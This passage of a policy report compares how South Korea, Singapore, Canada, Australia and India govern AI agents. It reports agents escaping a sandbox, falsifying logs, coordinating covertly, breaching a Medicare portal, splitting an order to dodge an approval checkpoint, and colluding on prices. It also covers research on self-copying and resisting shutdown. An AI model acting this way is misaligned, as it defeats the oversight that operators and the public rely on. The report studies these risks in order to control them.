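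- Chae Hyun-il of the same party and colleagues would require public bodies to carry out a security review before they use AI, control what it can access and prevent leaks of public data.
- Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and colleagues would let the state designate and supervise high-risk models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety.

The first bill is the most useful for regulating agents because it would apply to models of any size, and a small agent with a password it should not have can do as much harm as a large one. Kim Sung-won's group defends its own bill by arguing that current law has only general rules and no separate safety system for high-risk models. That argument overlooks Article 32, which suggests that the article had attracted little notice in its first six months. If officials could designate models by the danger they pose,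 they could also cover capable models below the computing threshold, as the European Commission already can. In August all nine bills were at an early stage, and several of the others would lighten the Act's duties or extend them to subjects such as workers' rights.

South Korean companies, especially start-ups, object that the Act burdens them before competitors elsewhere face anything similar. They argue that its terms are vague and that a firm with ten employees cannot afford a compliance department. In a survey by the industry group Startup Alliance shortly before the Act took effect, 98% of AI start-ups had no system for complying with it. In response to the objections, the government has suspended fines and offers guidance and a help desk.

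The objection has some force against the rules on labelling and high-impact uses, which can apply to very small companies. It has very little against Article 32, because no start-up trains a model with 10^26 operations, which costs at least tens of millions of dollars. A stronger complaint would be that Korean firms that obey the law compete with foreign firms that a $20,000 fine will not deter. The Act tries to address this by requiring large foreign providers to appoint a representative in South Korea whom the ministry can contact.

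### If an agent behaved dangerously in a test

Suppose an American developer with many customers in Japan and South Korea tests a new AI agent. The agent finds a flaw in its sandbox, reaches the internet and reads files on another company's server before an engineer stops it. Nothing is damaged. On paper, the two governments differ considerably in what they could require of the developer.

| | Japan today | Japan under the November outline | South Korea today |
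|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what happened | The government may ask | The government may demand it if serious harm has occurred or is likely | The ministry may investigate a suspected breach of Article 32, but until January 2027 only in exceptional cases |
| Improve its safeguards | Guidance and advice | A recommendation, then an order | An order to correct the breach |
| Penalty for refusing | None | Yes; amount undecided | Up to 30 million won |
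| Main condition | None, but the company can decline | A powerful service that people in Japan already use | A system that meets all three conditions in the decree |

The Korean ministry has the stronger position today, but its power depends on a breach of the law. If the developer had assessed the risks, monitored the test and stopped the agent within minutes, it may have done everything Article 32 requires, and the ministry would have no breach to correct. The Japanese outline is better in one respect, because officials could demand information when harm was likely, without having to suspect that the company had broken the law.

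Neither framework clearly covers an agent that its developer never releases. The Japanese outline regulates service providers, so a research model without users in Japan would probably fall outside it, even if the same company's public products are covered. The Korean duty to manage risks applies throughout a system's life, which should include testing, but the Act defines a developer as someone who both develops and provides AI. The ministry could argue that a company which provides any large model must manage the risks of all its large models. The company would answer that the Act covers only the systems the company provides. The evidence would also be on computers in California, outside Korea.

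## Singapore: rules of practice for organisations that deploy agents

Singapore's most detailed document on agents is for the organisations that deploy them, such as a bank that buys an agent from a software company and connects it to customer accounts. Japan and South Korea aimed their safety rules mainly at companies that build or provide powerful models.

### The National AI Strategy and the agent framework

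Singapore published a National AI Strategy in 2019 and a second one in December 2023. The second is mainly a growth plan, with a target of 15,000 AI practitioners, and it treats public trust as one of the conditions for growth. The government deals with agents separately, in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, both regulates and promotes the country's digital industry.

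Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched the framework at Davos on January 22, 2026. Her ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published version 1.5 in May and last updated it on June 5. The January version gave two short examples of the risks of interacting agents. The new version describes these risks at greater length, including agents that multiply without anyone tracking them and agents that coordinate without being told to, as agents at OpenAI did within weeks.

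Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. If an agent leaks customers' records, the company that deployed it is accountable under existing law whether or not it followed the framework.

### What an agent can reach and how freely it acts

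IMDA describes agents with two variables. "Action-space" is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on the tools and systems it can reach and on its permissions there. "Autonomy" is how far the agent decides for itself how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. For an agent that buys supplies for a group of restaurants, the two might combine like this:

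| | Small action-space | Large action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Little autonomy | Reads stock levels and fills in an order form by a fixed procedure | Can order and pay, but a manager approves each step |
| Much autonomy | Works out what the kitchens need and drafts orders, but cannot send them | Chooses suppliers, orders and pays on its own |

A company can restrict either an agent's autonomy or the actions available to it to make up for leaving the other less restricted. For example, it can let an agent reason freely about what to buy if the agent has no means of paying. This is harder with agents that operate an ordinary computer by mouse and keyboard, because they can do almost anything a person at the same screen could do.

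### Limiting risk before deployment

In the first of the framework's four parts, a company decides whether an agent is suitable for the job. IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood. Impact depends on how much error is acceptable in the work, what sensitive data the agent can access, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether someone can undo its actions. Likelihood rises with autonomy, with the complexity of the task and the system, and with reliance on a vendor whose product the company cannot inspect. Access to outside systems increases both, because a connected agent can send data out and receive hostile instructions.

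Dayos, a company that automates business software, graded its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The scheme is sensible, but password resets show a weakness in it. They are easy to reverse, but criminals commonly use them to take over accounts, so a reversible action can still do lasting harm.

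Once a company has chosen a task, IMDA wants it to limit the agent's tools, its freedom to depart from set procedures and the damage it can do if it malfunctions. IMDA prefers that companies enforce these limits in software rather than rely on the agent to obey instructions. An agent might use a payment tool despite being told not to, but it will get an error message if it lacks permission to use the tool.

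### Agent identity and delegated permissions

The same part of the framework covers identity, which is the basis for traceability. IMDA recommends that every agent have its own identity that others can verify cryptographically. Typically, the agent's software signs each request with a secret key, and the recipient checks the signature with a matching public key. The company ties the identity to an accountable person, department or supervising agent. It also records whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user, and keeps all identities in one central register so that staff can find and remove agents that are no longer needed.

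Permissions should cover a specific task, expire when a set time or session ends, and not pass to another agent. An agent should never have more authority than the person it acts for. Otherwise any employee could get round a restriction by asking an agent to act instead. For example, if a purchasing agent's role allows orders up to S$2,000 but a junior cook may order only up to S$500, the agent's limit is S$500 when the cook uses it.

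Current login systems are poorly suited to agents. They generally assume one person with a fixed set of permissions, while one agent may serve 50 people with different permissions, or create several more agents to help with a task and delete them a minute later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that researchers increasingly favour "on-behalf-of" delegation, in which the agent presents a credential that proves which agent it is and who authorised it, rather than logging in as the user. If an agent makes a payment for an accountant, the records then show that the agent made it. Some of this already works on the open web, where OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests so that sites can confirm they are genuine.

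### Human accountability and approval checkpoints

The second part covers who is responsible for an agent. Senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults. IMDA also wants vendor contracts to specify who is responsible for security and data protection. If a vendor will not provide features such as logs or a separate identity for each agent, the company should consider another product or give the agent less to do.

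IMDA suggests checkpoints at which people approve high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments and deletions, and unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice the normal length. Users may add their own checkpoints. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. CodeBuddy, Tencent's programming agent, explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval. It can also ask again about a type of command the user has already approved if a new one contains something suspicious.

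Reviewers tend to trust a system that has usually been right, a tendency known as automation bias. Version 1.5 therefore recommends measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. A low rejection rate alone is weak evidence of automation bias, because the agent may rarely make mistakes. A company could test its reviewers by including a few requests that any careful reviewer would refuse. IMDA advises that the system refuse an action by default if no reviewer is available.

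### Technical controls, tests and logs

Before deployment, testers should check whether the agent completes the task, follows company policy, uses the right tools in the right order and copes with errors. They should examine each step as well as the final result, and test agents both separately and together. At the property company City Developments, testers used seven accounts across four areas of the business to check whether the agent kept data from users without access to it. For example, they logged in as someone with access only to property data and gradually steered the conversation towards a hotel's revenue.

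IMDA also recommends repeating tests many times, because agents do not always act the same way. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 200, the chance that 20 independent runs will all look fine is (199/200)^20, or about 90%. With 500 runs, it falls to about 8%.

Since no test covers everything, companies should introduce agents gradually. GovTech, the government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to developers in other agencies, after adding central logging and a list of approved connections.

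Logs let a company intervene while an agent is running and reconstruct events afterwards. IMDA advises companies to decide first what the logs are for and to prioritise risky actions, such as payments and changes to databases. The logs should record what the user asked, which tools the agent called and how it reasoned. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one should pause the agent until a person has reviewed it, and a catastrophic failure may mean shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback.

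Nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure, especially since OpenAI's agents tried to falsify theirs. Logs also need protection from outsiders, because they collect passwords, customer data and other sensitive details in one place. When a chain includes agents from several companies, Casper and Mindermann make whoever coordinates the chain responsible for keeping the records consistent. This is reasonable in principle, but an open market of agents may have no coordinator.

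### What users need to know

The fourth part distinguishes people who deal with an agent, such as customers, from employees who use one in their work. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, how it uses their data and which human to contact if it goes wrong. Employees also need training in common failures, such as an agent getting stuck in a loop after an error.

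IMDA is also concerned that companies may lose skills. Agents are taking over the simple tasks on which new staff used to learn, so a company may discover during an outage that nobody knows how to do the work by hand. The lack of experience also weakens the checkpoints in the second part, because someone who has never bought supplies is unlikely to spot a strange order.

### A purchasing agent, from risk assessment to incident

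Suppose the restaurant group spends about S$20,000 a week on supplies and wants an agent to do the buying. The agent will handle money and suppliers' bank details. It will read suppliers' websites, where someone could plant a hidden instruction, and many of its payments will be hard to reverse. The group decides that an error could have a serious impact, so it restricts the agent's action-space. The agent may buy only from 30 approved suppliers and cannot change their bank details. The purchasing manager must approve any order above S$2,000.

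The group copies another control from Terminal 3, a data privacy company whose payroll agent appears in IMDA's framework. Before each monthly payroll, Terminal 3's human resources director issues a credential that specifies which records the agent may use and caps the amount it may transfer at total base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The restaurant group's manager likewise signs an authorisation every Monday, with a ceiling of S$22,000 for the week.

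By one Thursday the agent has spent S$18,000. A mistake in the stock count then leads it to conclude that the kitchens have no prawns for the weekend. It tries to order S$6,000 worth, but the manager is on a flight and can't approve the order, so the system refuses it by default. The agent splits it into four orders of S$1,500, none of which needs approval. The first two go through and bring the total to S$21,000. The third would take it to S$22,500, so the payment system blocks it and alerts an accountant.

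The accountant suspends the agent's permission to pay, leaves it able to read stock levels, and calls the supplier, who cancels one order but has already sent the other. The log shows which agent placed the orders, who authorised it, and what stock figure it had read. The agent's written reasoning mentions avoiding a delay. IMDA warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent did, but the group can fix the fault without knowing why the agent acted as it did. It corrects the stock count, applies the S$2,000 limit to each supplier's daily total, and adds a test in which the manager is unavailable. It restores the agent's access to payments only after making these changes.

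The approval checkpoint failed because the agent could avoid it without breaking any rule the software enforced, but the weekly ceiling worked because it applied however the agent divided its orders. The group still has S$1,500 worth of prawns it did not need and must pay for them because the supplier did nothing wrong.

### From capabilities to risks and controls

IMDA's framework lists things for a company to consider, but leaves the company to work out which risks its own agent has. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) offer a method for this, the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, and Lee works at the Singapore University of Technology and Design.

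They start with what an agent can do, not with the particular tools it uses. Dozens of products search the web, and a single connection to a programming platform may let an agent both read and change code, so a rulebook for each tool would be inconsistent and soon out of date. Their list has 13 capabilities, including code execution, internet access, delegation to other agents and "business transactions", which covers payments and other commitments to outsiders. The method has four steps:

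1. List the system's elements, which are its capabilities, its components (such as the model and its memory) and its design (such as access controls).
2. For each element, consider three ways it could fail. The agent may make a mistake, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction.
3. Match each failure to one or more of nine hazards, such as a data breach, a service outage or illegal activity, and enter the result in a risk register.
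4. Attach controls that make the failure less likely or less harmful, starting with a basic set that every system must have.

The purchasing agent has internet access, so an outsider could manipulate it by hiding an instruction in a supplier's web page. To reduce this risk, the group could restrict the agent to approved sites and keep bank details out of its reach.

The full list has 20 elements, so the method produces 20 × 3 × 9 = 540 possible combinations. Many make no sense, and Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. That keeps the register manageable, but a new kind of failure may be missing from it until it has happened to someone else. Most of the hazards concern security and harmful content. An agent that buys too many prawns by mistake fits none of them well, although overspending is probably a restaurant owner's first worry.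 Khoo and colleagues accept that considerable risk is likely to remain after a company has added its controls.

### The Singapore Consensus on loss of control

Neither framework includes much about AI systems that escape human control altogether. Singapore addresses that danger mainly through research. In May 2026 it hosted a two-day meeting of more than 100 scientists, developers and officials from 13 countries, which led to the 2026 Singapore Consensus in July. The steering committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Other contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and people from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office. They took part as individuals, so the document does not bind their employers or governments. Even so,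 few other documents on AI safety have contributors from both the leading American and Chinese developers.

Casper and Mindermann define loss of control much as Bengio and colleagues do, and include cases in which people gradually hand over control or deliberately release a highly autonomous system. To assess the risk, researchers would test whether a system has the abilities it would need, such as evading oversight, obtaining money and computing power, carrying out cyberattacks and doing AI research. They would also study how often and why it uses those abilities against its operators.

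Researchers can already test for some early signs, such as whether a model copies itself or resists shutdown under particular conditions. Casper and Mindermann treat the results as evidence about single abilities, and they judged in July that AI systems could not yet cause a full loss of control. They also concede that assessing this risk is still closer to prediction than to an empirical science. Their research priorities include:

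- tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested
- "red lines" precise enough that an evaluator can tell when a system has crossed one
- ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems
- measures of how much AI research the AI systems themselves are doing, and of whether safety work is keeping up
- secure ways for outside authorities to learn about powerful models that a company uses only internally

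The last two concern recursive self-improvement and models that never go on sale, both gaps in most of the national plans. However, the document sets research priorities rather than policy, and not all contributors agree on how to rank them.

### Whether guidance for deployers can reach a developer

One objection to Singapore's approach is that a restaurant group cannot make a dangerous model safe. It can restrict its own agent, but it has no say in how the developer trained the model or what the developer runs in its own laboratory. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, did not involve a deployer.

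Singapore's other work partly answers this question. A companion to the Consensus sets out ten principles for managing agents and, for those it covers in most detail, divides the work between the companies involved. Under the principle of traceable identity, the model's developer should say where the model comes from and announce important changes to it. The agent's developer should build the system that issues credentials, the deployer should manage them, and the cloud provider should make sure that a stolen credential does not work elsewhere. Another principle is that an agent should have a stop mechanism it cannot disable.

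The government also works directly with developers. Google, IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency tested how agents that operate a computer handle possible public-sector tasks. In a significant number of cases, an agent helping someone apply for social assistance included personal details the application did not need. In another test, a malicious chatbot sometimes persuaded an agent to visit an arbitrary web address. Developers can use such findings to improve their products for customers everywhere.

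All of this depends on developers' consent, since the companion's principles are voluntary and Google chose to take part in the tests. The objection is therefore correct about laboratories, where Singapore has offered research and advice but no rules. It is weaker for everyday deployments, where the deployer decides whether an agent can pay suppliers, read every mailbox or delete a database. European law still has a gap for these deployments, and Singapore's guidance is among the most practical available.

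## Canada, Australia and India: growth strategies and their safety provisions

Canada, Australia and India wrote their AI strategies mainly to get more people and businesses using AI and to depend less on foreign suppliers. The most capable models come from American and Chinese companies, so all three governments have to manage systems developed abroad. All three strategies predate OpenAI's disclosure of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and they differ widely in how much attention they give autonomous systems.

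| | India, November 2025 | Australia, December 2025 (safety chapter) | Canada, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Fifth of six listed risks, with measures attached | No mention, apart from a reference to artificial general intelligence | No mention |
| AI agents | A warning about agents that coordinate secretly | No mention | A reason to label safe products; also a tool for students |
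| AI-enabled attack | A threat to critical infrastructure | "Cyber threats" and AI-enabled crime, in general terms | Threats from "advanced AI systems", which the government will tackle with developers |
| Money for the safety institute | No sum | A$29.9 million | C$50 million |
| New safety duties for frontier developers | None | None | None |

### Loss of control in India's guidelines

The Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) has seven principles, one of which is "Innovation over Restraint". The committee that wrote it, which the electronics and IT ministry set up in July 2025, lists loss of control as a risk to public order and safety and explains that AI systems can change in ways that are hard to predict. This is the milder sense of "loss of control", since it would cover a trading program that behaves unexpectedly for ten minutes.

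To address the risk, the committee says people should be able to review and override an AI system's output at critical decision points, before it does harm. Where a system acts too fast for that, as in high-speed share trading, it suggests automated checks, built-in limits and circuit breakers. A circuit breaker halts activity when a measurement crosses a set limit. Indian stock exchanges, for example, suspend trading when a main share index moves by 10%. A bank could similarly freeze an AI agent's payments if the agent made more than 20 in a minute, without anyone having to work out why. In critical sectors, the committee also wants regular testing and monitoring, audit trails and reporting protocols.

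Elsewhere the committee warns that highly autonomous agents may force governments to rethink their approach. It adds that advanced systems might develop covert ways to communicate, or collaborate in ways that cause "disruptive loss of control". This was a good forecast, made eight months before OpenAI understood what its agents were doing on their message board.

The measures have little legal force. The committee recommends that the government "require" human oversight, especially in critical infrastructure, but its general approach is voluntary. It concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage, and it advises regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary. India also prefers to have existing regulators oversee uses of AI rather than regulate the underlying technology. The central bank could therefore supervise an Indian bank's AI agent, but no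 regulator is responsible for supervising the company that trained the model.

In December 2025 the government's Press Information Bureau (2025) wrote that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". This overstates what guidelines can do. As the Bureau also noted, enforcement remains with the regulators for each sector, who can act only within their existing legal powers. However, the committee expects some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matures, and it lists new laws among its long-term options.

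The committee also proposes a national database where companies could report AI incidents in confidence and without fear of penalties. In the main text, an incident has to lead to harm, but in the glossary, unpredictable behaviour that could cause harm is enough. The glossary's definition is better because near misses would count.

India's AI Safety Institute is to test systems, draft standards and advise regulators, but it cannot give orders. The committee asks the government to give the institute "adequate resources" but gives no figure. It does report that India is making 38,231 graphics processors available to start-ups and researchers at subsidised rates.

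### What replaced Canada's AI bill

In its survey of foreign law, the Indian committee described Canada's AI bill as still before parliament and Australia's mandatory guardrails as under discussion. Both countries had moved towards India's position. The Canadian bill had lapsed ten months earlier, and the safety chapter Australia published a month after the survey did not include the guardrails.

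Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. Ministers later proposed adding duties for general-purpose models. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended parliament, leaving in place a voluntary code on generative AI that the government had published in 2023 as a stopgap until the bill took effect.

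Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a new strategy, AI for All, on June 4, 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The text, the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, contains no direct replacement for the lapsed bill. The government promises several narrower measures instead:

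- a privacy law that gives people more control over their data
- an online safety law, alongside legal tools against deepfakes and protections for people who use chatbots
- a certification programme that helps buyers recognise trustworthy AI products
- more money for technical standards and for the Canadian AI Safety Institute

None of these measures would require a frontier developer to test whether its model evades oversight or attacks other computers. A certificate might help a hospital choose a safer agent, but a developer would have no reason to get a research model certified if it never sells it. The public had asked for more, including risk-based regulation and strong liability laws. Both are among the main themes in ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* (2026), the industry department's summary of a consultation with over 11,300 respondents.

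The government's main concern is that Canadians use too little AI. About 12% of businesses used it to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and the target is 60% by 2034. Ministers believe that low trust and poor knowledge of AI are holding people back, so they present safety as a way to speed up adoption. That gives them a reason to spend on safety, but it favours spending on dangers that customers can see. Parents who have heard about deepfakes may avoid AI, but few small firms will put off buying AI software because a laboratory has poor monitoring.

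The strategy presents agents mostly as products. The government cites their growing use as a reason for clearer safety labels and wants every post-secondary student to have access to a "trusted" agent. In the passage on attacks, it promises to work with frontier companies and other countries to protect critical systems from advanced AI, but does not say what happens if a company declines. It also mentions monitoring and reporting AI incidents, but includes neither in its list of actions.

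The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in 2024, will receive C$50 million to track risks, do technical research and publish evaluations of models. A new programme to help artists use AI will receive the same amount, and subsidised computing for smaller companies will receive C$700 million. Safety is therefore a small part of the plan, although the institute may still have enough money, since computers cost more than researchers.

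Canada also has two assets that Australia and India lack. The first is Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and public bodies. The government counts it among the world's few frontier developers, which is generous because it does not rival the leading American and Chinese laboratories. The second is LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, which is developing AI that could oversee companies' AI agents. This work is still research, but if it succeeds, it may do more to control autonomous systems than anything else in the strategy.

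The strategy's emphasis on sovereignty has some value for safety too. Ministers want computing infrastructure that a foreign government cannot restrict or withdraw. Eight days after they published the strategy, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Domestic data centres would also make it easier for Canadian authorities to disconnect an agent running on Canadian machines, but would not help with one running elsewhere.

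### Australia's mandatory guardrails and the plan that left them out

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, along with a voluntary safety standard, according to Public Spectrum. The proposal also covered general-purpose models. Its ten guardrails included testing before and after deployment, human control, record-keeping and compliance checks. They would have made evaluation and some traceability legal requirements well before most people had used an AI agent.

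The safety chapter of the December 2025 National AI Plan, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), instead makes existing law the foundation for dealing with AI and leaves each regulator responsible for its own field. It does not mention the 2024 proposal. Whether or not ministers had formally abandoned the guardrails, nobody was now preparing companies for them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the plan as a roadmap rather than a concrete programme of legislation.

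The chapter does not discuss agents or loss of control. The department writes that AI will probably worsen existing threats to national security and create unknown ones, and that security agencies are working with partners on the prospect of artificial general intelligence. In a major AI incident, officials would follow the government's general crisis framework. The department promises to consider how that framework should deal with harm from AI, and says the government will "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proves necessary.

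Australia's main new body is the AI Safety Institute, which has A$29.9 million in funding, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan* (2025). The institute studies "upstream" risks, such as a model's ability to find software flaws, and "downstream" harms, such as somebody using a model to commit fraud. It passes its findings to ministers and regulators, who decide what to do. It lists autonomous agents among its research subjects and has memorandums of understanding on safety and security with frontier developers. These agreements may give it useful information, but they do not give it a right to inspect.

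### Agents that meet other agents

The Australian institute's first publication, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), appeared on August 10. It concerns AI agents that interact across organisations, a subject that most national plans barely cover. Its premise is that a group of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe. The institute commissioned the study from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation that had examined groups of agents inside a single organisation in 2025.

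The study sorts cases by who can set rules for all the agents involved.

| Who governs the agents | Example | A failure that can arise | Possible controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Programming agents working on a company's private code | One agent's error spreads to the others | Fixed message formats; different underlying models; a way to restore an earlier state |
| Several organisations under shared rules | A buyer's agent negotiating with a supplier's agent | Competing agents raise prices together, though nobody told them to | Shared monitoring; a circuit breaker for suspicious patterns |
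| Nobody | Agents that meet on the open internet | One agent poses as many and vouches for itself | Identities tied to a known person or company; narrow permissions |

In one public experiment, an agent invented a contact list and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The rest of the group treated the file as proof that the list had existed and been corrupted, and abandoned their work to try to recover it. They carried on even though people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Advice from people was therefore not enough oversight, and someone needed to be able to pause the group or return it to an earlier state.

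The coordination in the price example is harder to detect because two shops' agents can each notice that the other matches its increases and learn to keep raising prices without exchanging a message. An inspector who examined either agent alone would find nothing wrong. The study suggests pooling data from all the participants to look for synchronised changes, and testing whether agents behave differently when told that nobody is watching.

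Organisations have the most control in the first row, but only if they know that their agents are interacting. According to the study, agents may start interacting by accident when they work on separate tasks in the same environment. OpenAI governed every agent in the July break-in, but that authority was of little use until staff understood what the agents were doing. In the last row, most of the necessary infrastructure, such as registers of agents' identities, is not yet widely available. The Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* connects the subject directly to keeping control of AI systems. But the study is guidance that no company has to follow.

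### The case for existing law and shared testing

The three governments have reasonable grounds for not starting with a new law. Fraud, hacking and unsafe products are already illegal, whether or not someone uses AI. An Australian Treasury review found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for other goods and services. The Indian committee similarly says that existing criminal and IT laws cover deepfakes that impersonate people. Regulators also know their industries, and a law about a particular kind of model may be out of date before it takes effect.

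There is also an economic argument for light regulation. Amlan Mohanty, a lead writer of the Indian guidelines, told the German broadcaster DW that self-regulation and voluntary measures give developers more freedom to innovate than the EU's detailed rules do. A country trying to attract AI companies may not want to be the first in its region to impose heavy duties on them.

Testing frontier models is expensive and few specialists can do it, so it would be wasteful for every country to repeat the same tests. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an international exercise in which Australia and Canada helped test agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber risks. The exercise aimed to develop shared methods rather than to approve particular products. In May 2026 Britain's technology department,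 DSIT, announced a pact with Australia on AI security risks (DSIT, 2026), and Canada's strategy mentions sharing evaluation expertise with the Australian institute. Such cooperation is probably the best way for a small institute to learn quickly.

Existing law works best against misuse, where there is a person to investigate, and is much weaker against an attack that nobody intended. Under shared testing, governments that rely on a partner's results also depend on that partner's access, and the British institute lost some of its access for a time in September 2026. Even with good access, a test result gives a government no power to make a foreign developer fix the fault.

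### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching the cost of public healthcare entered parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), it accessed both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in September and raised it in a speech at the United Nations. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems might have been compromised, and that Albanese complained to Sam Altman that OpenAI had disclosed the incident too late.

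Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Albanese disagree about what happened. OpenAI acknowledges that the model reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese said that it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Both said there was no evidence that anyone's medical records had been accessed. The portal was designed to let anonymous visitors download statistics, so part of the problem may have been a poor barrier between its public and private areas.

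The harm was therefore limited, but the incident supports the critics' main argument. A country without a frontier developer can still be attacked by a frontier model. It may also be among the last to find out, because the logs needed to explain an agent's behaviour are on the developer's computers. Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI 84 days after it happened. If the agent had been damaging the system during that time, Australian officials could have blocked its connection once they noticed it, but only OpenAI could have shut the agent down.

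Campaigners had made this argument a year earlier. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) describes a survey in which 80% of the experts judged Australia's measures inadequate against unauthorised actions by agents, and 86% judged them inadequate against misuse of open-weight models. The survey comes from a group that campaigns for stronger rules, and experts who were already worried may have been more willing to answer. The Medicare incident is better evidence than the survey, although a single incident cannot show how common the problem is.

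A national law might not have prevented the intrusion. Better security on the portal might have stopped it regardless of the law, and an Australian statute cannot easily govern a laboratory in San Francisco. A reporting duty would not help against someone who runs an open-weight model on a rented server, since there may be no company to report anything. Against such attacks, a country without frontier developers depends on the same defences as every other country.

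### Australia changes course

Australian policy had begun to change before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. In mid-July Albanese announced an Office of AI, within the prime minister's department, to draft new standards for AI. Information Age reported that the government expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the office would also coordinate AI work across government, and ministers would treat AI as an urgent priority for defence and national security.

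That first version had little to do with autonomous attacks. The safety priorities that Australian Government ministers published soon afterwards included a digital duty of care, privacy, safety at work and consumer protection. Fraser (2026), an academic, lists shopping by AI agents among the consumer risks. A duty of care could still be useful, because it would make companies deal with foreseeable harm before it occurs. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, called the proposed standards and office a good starting point, but said nobody yet knew how well the government would carry them out.

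Politicians were also divided. The Augusta-Margaret River Times reported that opposition leader Angus Taylor accused Albanese of subjecting AI to too much bureaucracy, while Greens senator David Shoebridge feared the government would favour big technology companies and called for an independent regulator.

On November 10 the government announced a regulator and much firmer duties. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, presents them as a response to the Medicare incident. Frontier developers would have to:

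- assess the risks of their systems
- protect them with security controls during both development and deployment
- let third parties evaluate their models
- report incidents to the government
- keep publishing information about their safety and security frameworks

Breach reports would be mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that the regulator could punish companies that failed to comply.

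The proposal revives several ideas from 2024, including testing and outside checks, but applies them only to developers of the most advanced models. The 2024 guardrails would also have covered businesses that use AI in high-risk settings. Under the new proposal, only existing law would apply to a hospital that gives an ordinary agent too much access. For frontier developers, though, the proposal could go further than most rules that begin with a product's release, because it includes security during development.

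The duties would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). A country without its own frontier developers can gain some influence over foreign ones this way, because companies that want its customers have to accept its conditions. These conditions may not keep out every agent, since an agent can reach an Australian website even if its developer sells nothing there. Australia is also a fairly small market, so a company might delay a product rather than accept unusual demands. The government could reduce that risk by accepting evaluations and reports that developers already prepare for the EU.

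None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government had set no date for introducing the bill, and many details, such as which models count as frontier and how soon a company must report, will depend on its text. India would have more bargaining power than Australia if it tried the same approach, since few developers would give up a market of more than 1.4 billion people. Its 2025 guidelines advise against licences or mandatory approvals, but leave the government free to impose a reporting duty or require outside tests if it decides voluntary measures have failed.

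## How well testing, tracing and guardrails work on autonomous systems

Evidence on whether evaluation, traceability and guardrails work comes mainly from laboratory tests, collections of incident reports and a few accidents that showed which safeguards worked. This evidence is much better for some measures than others.

### Why a passed test may not predict behaviour in use

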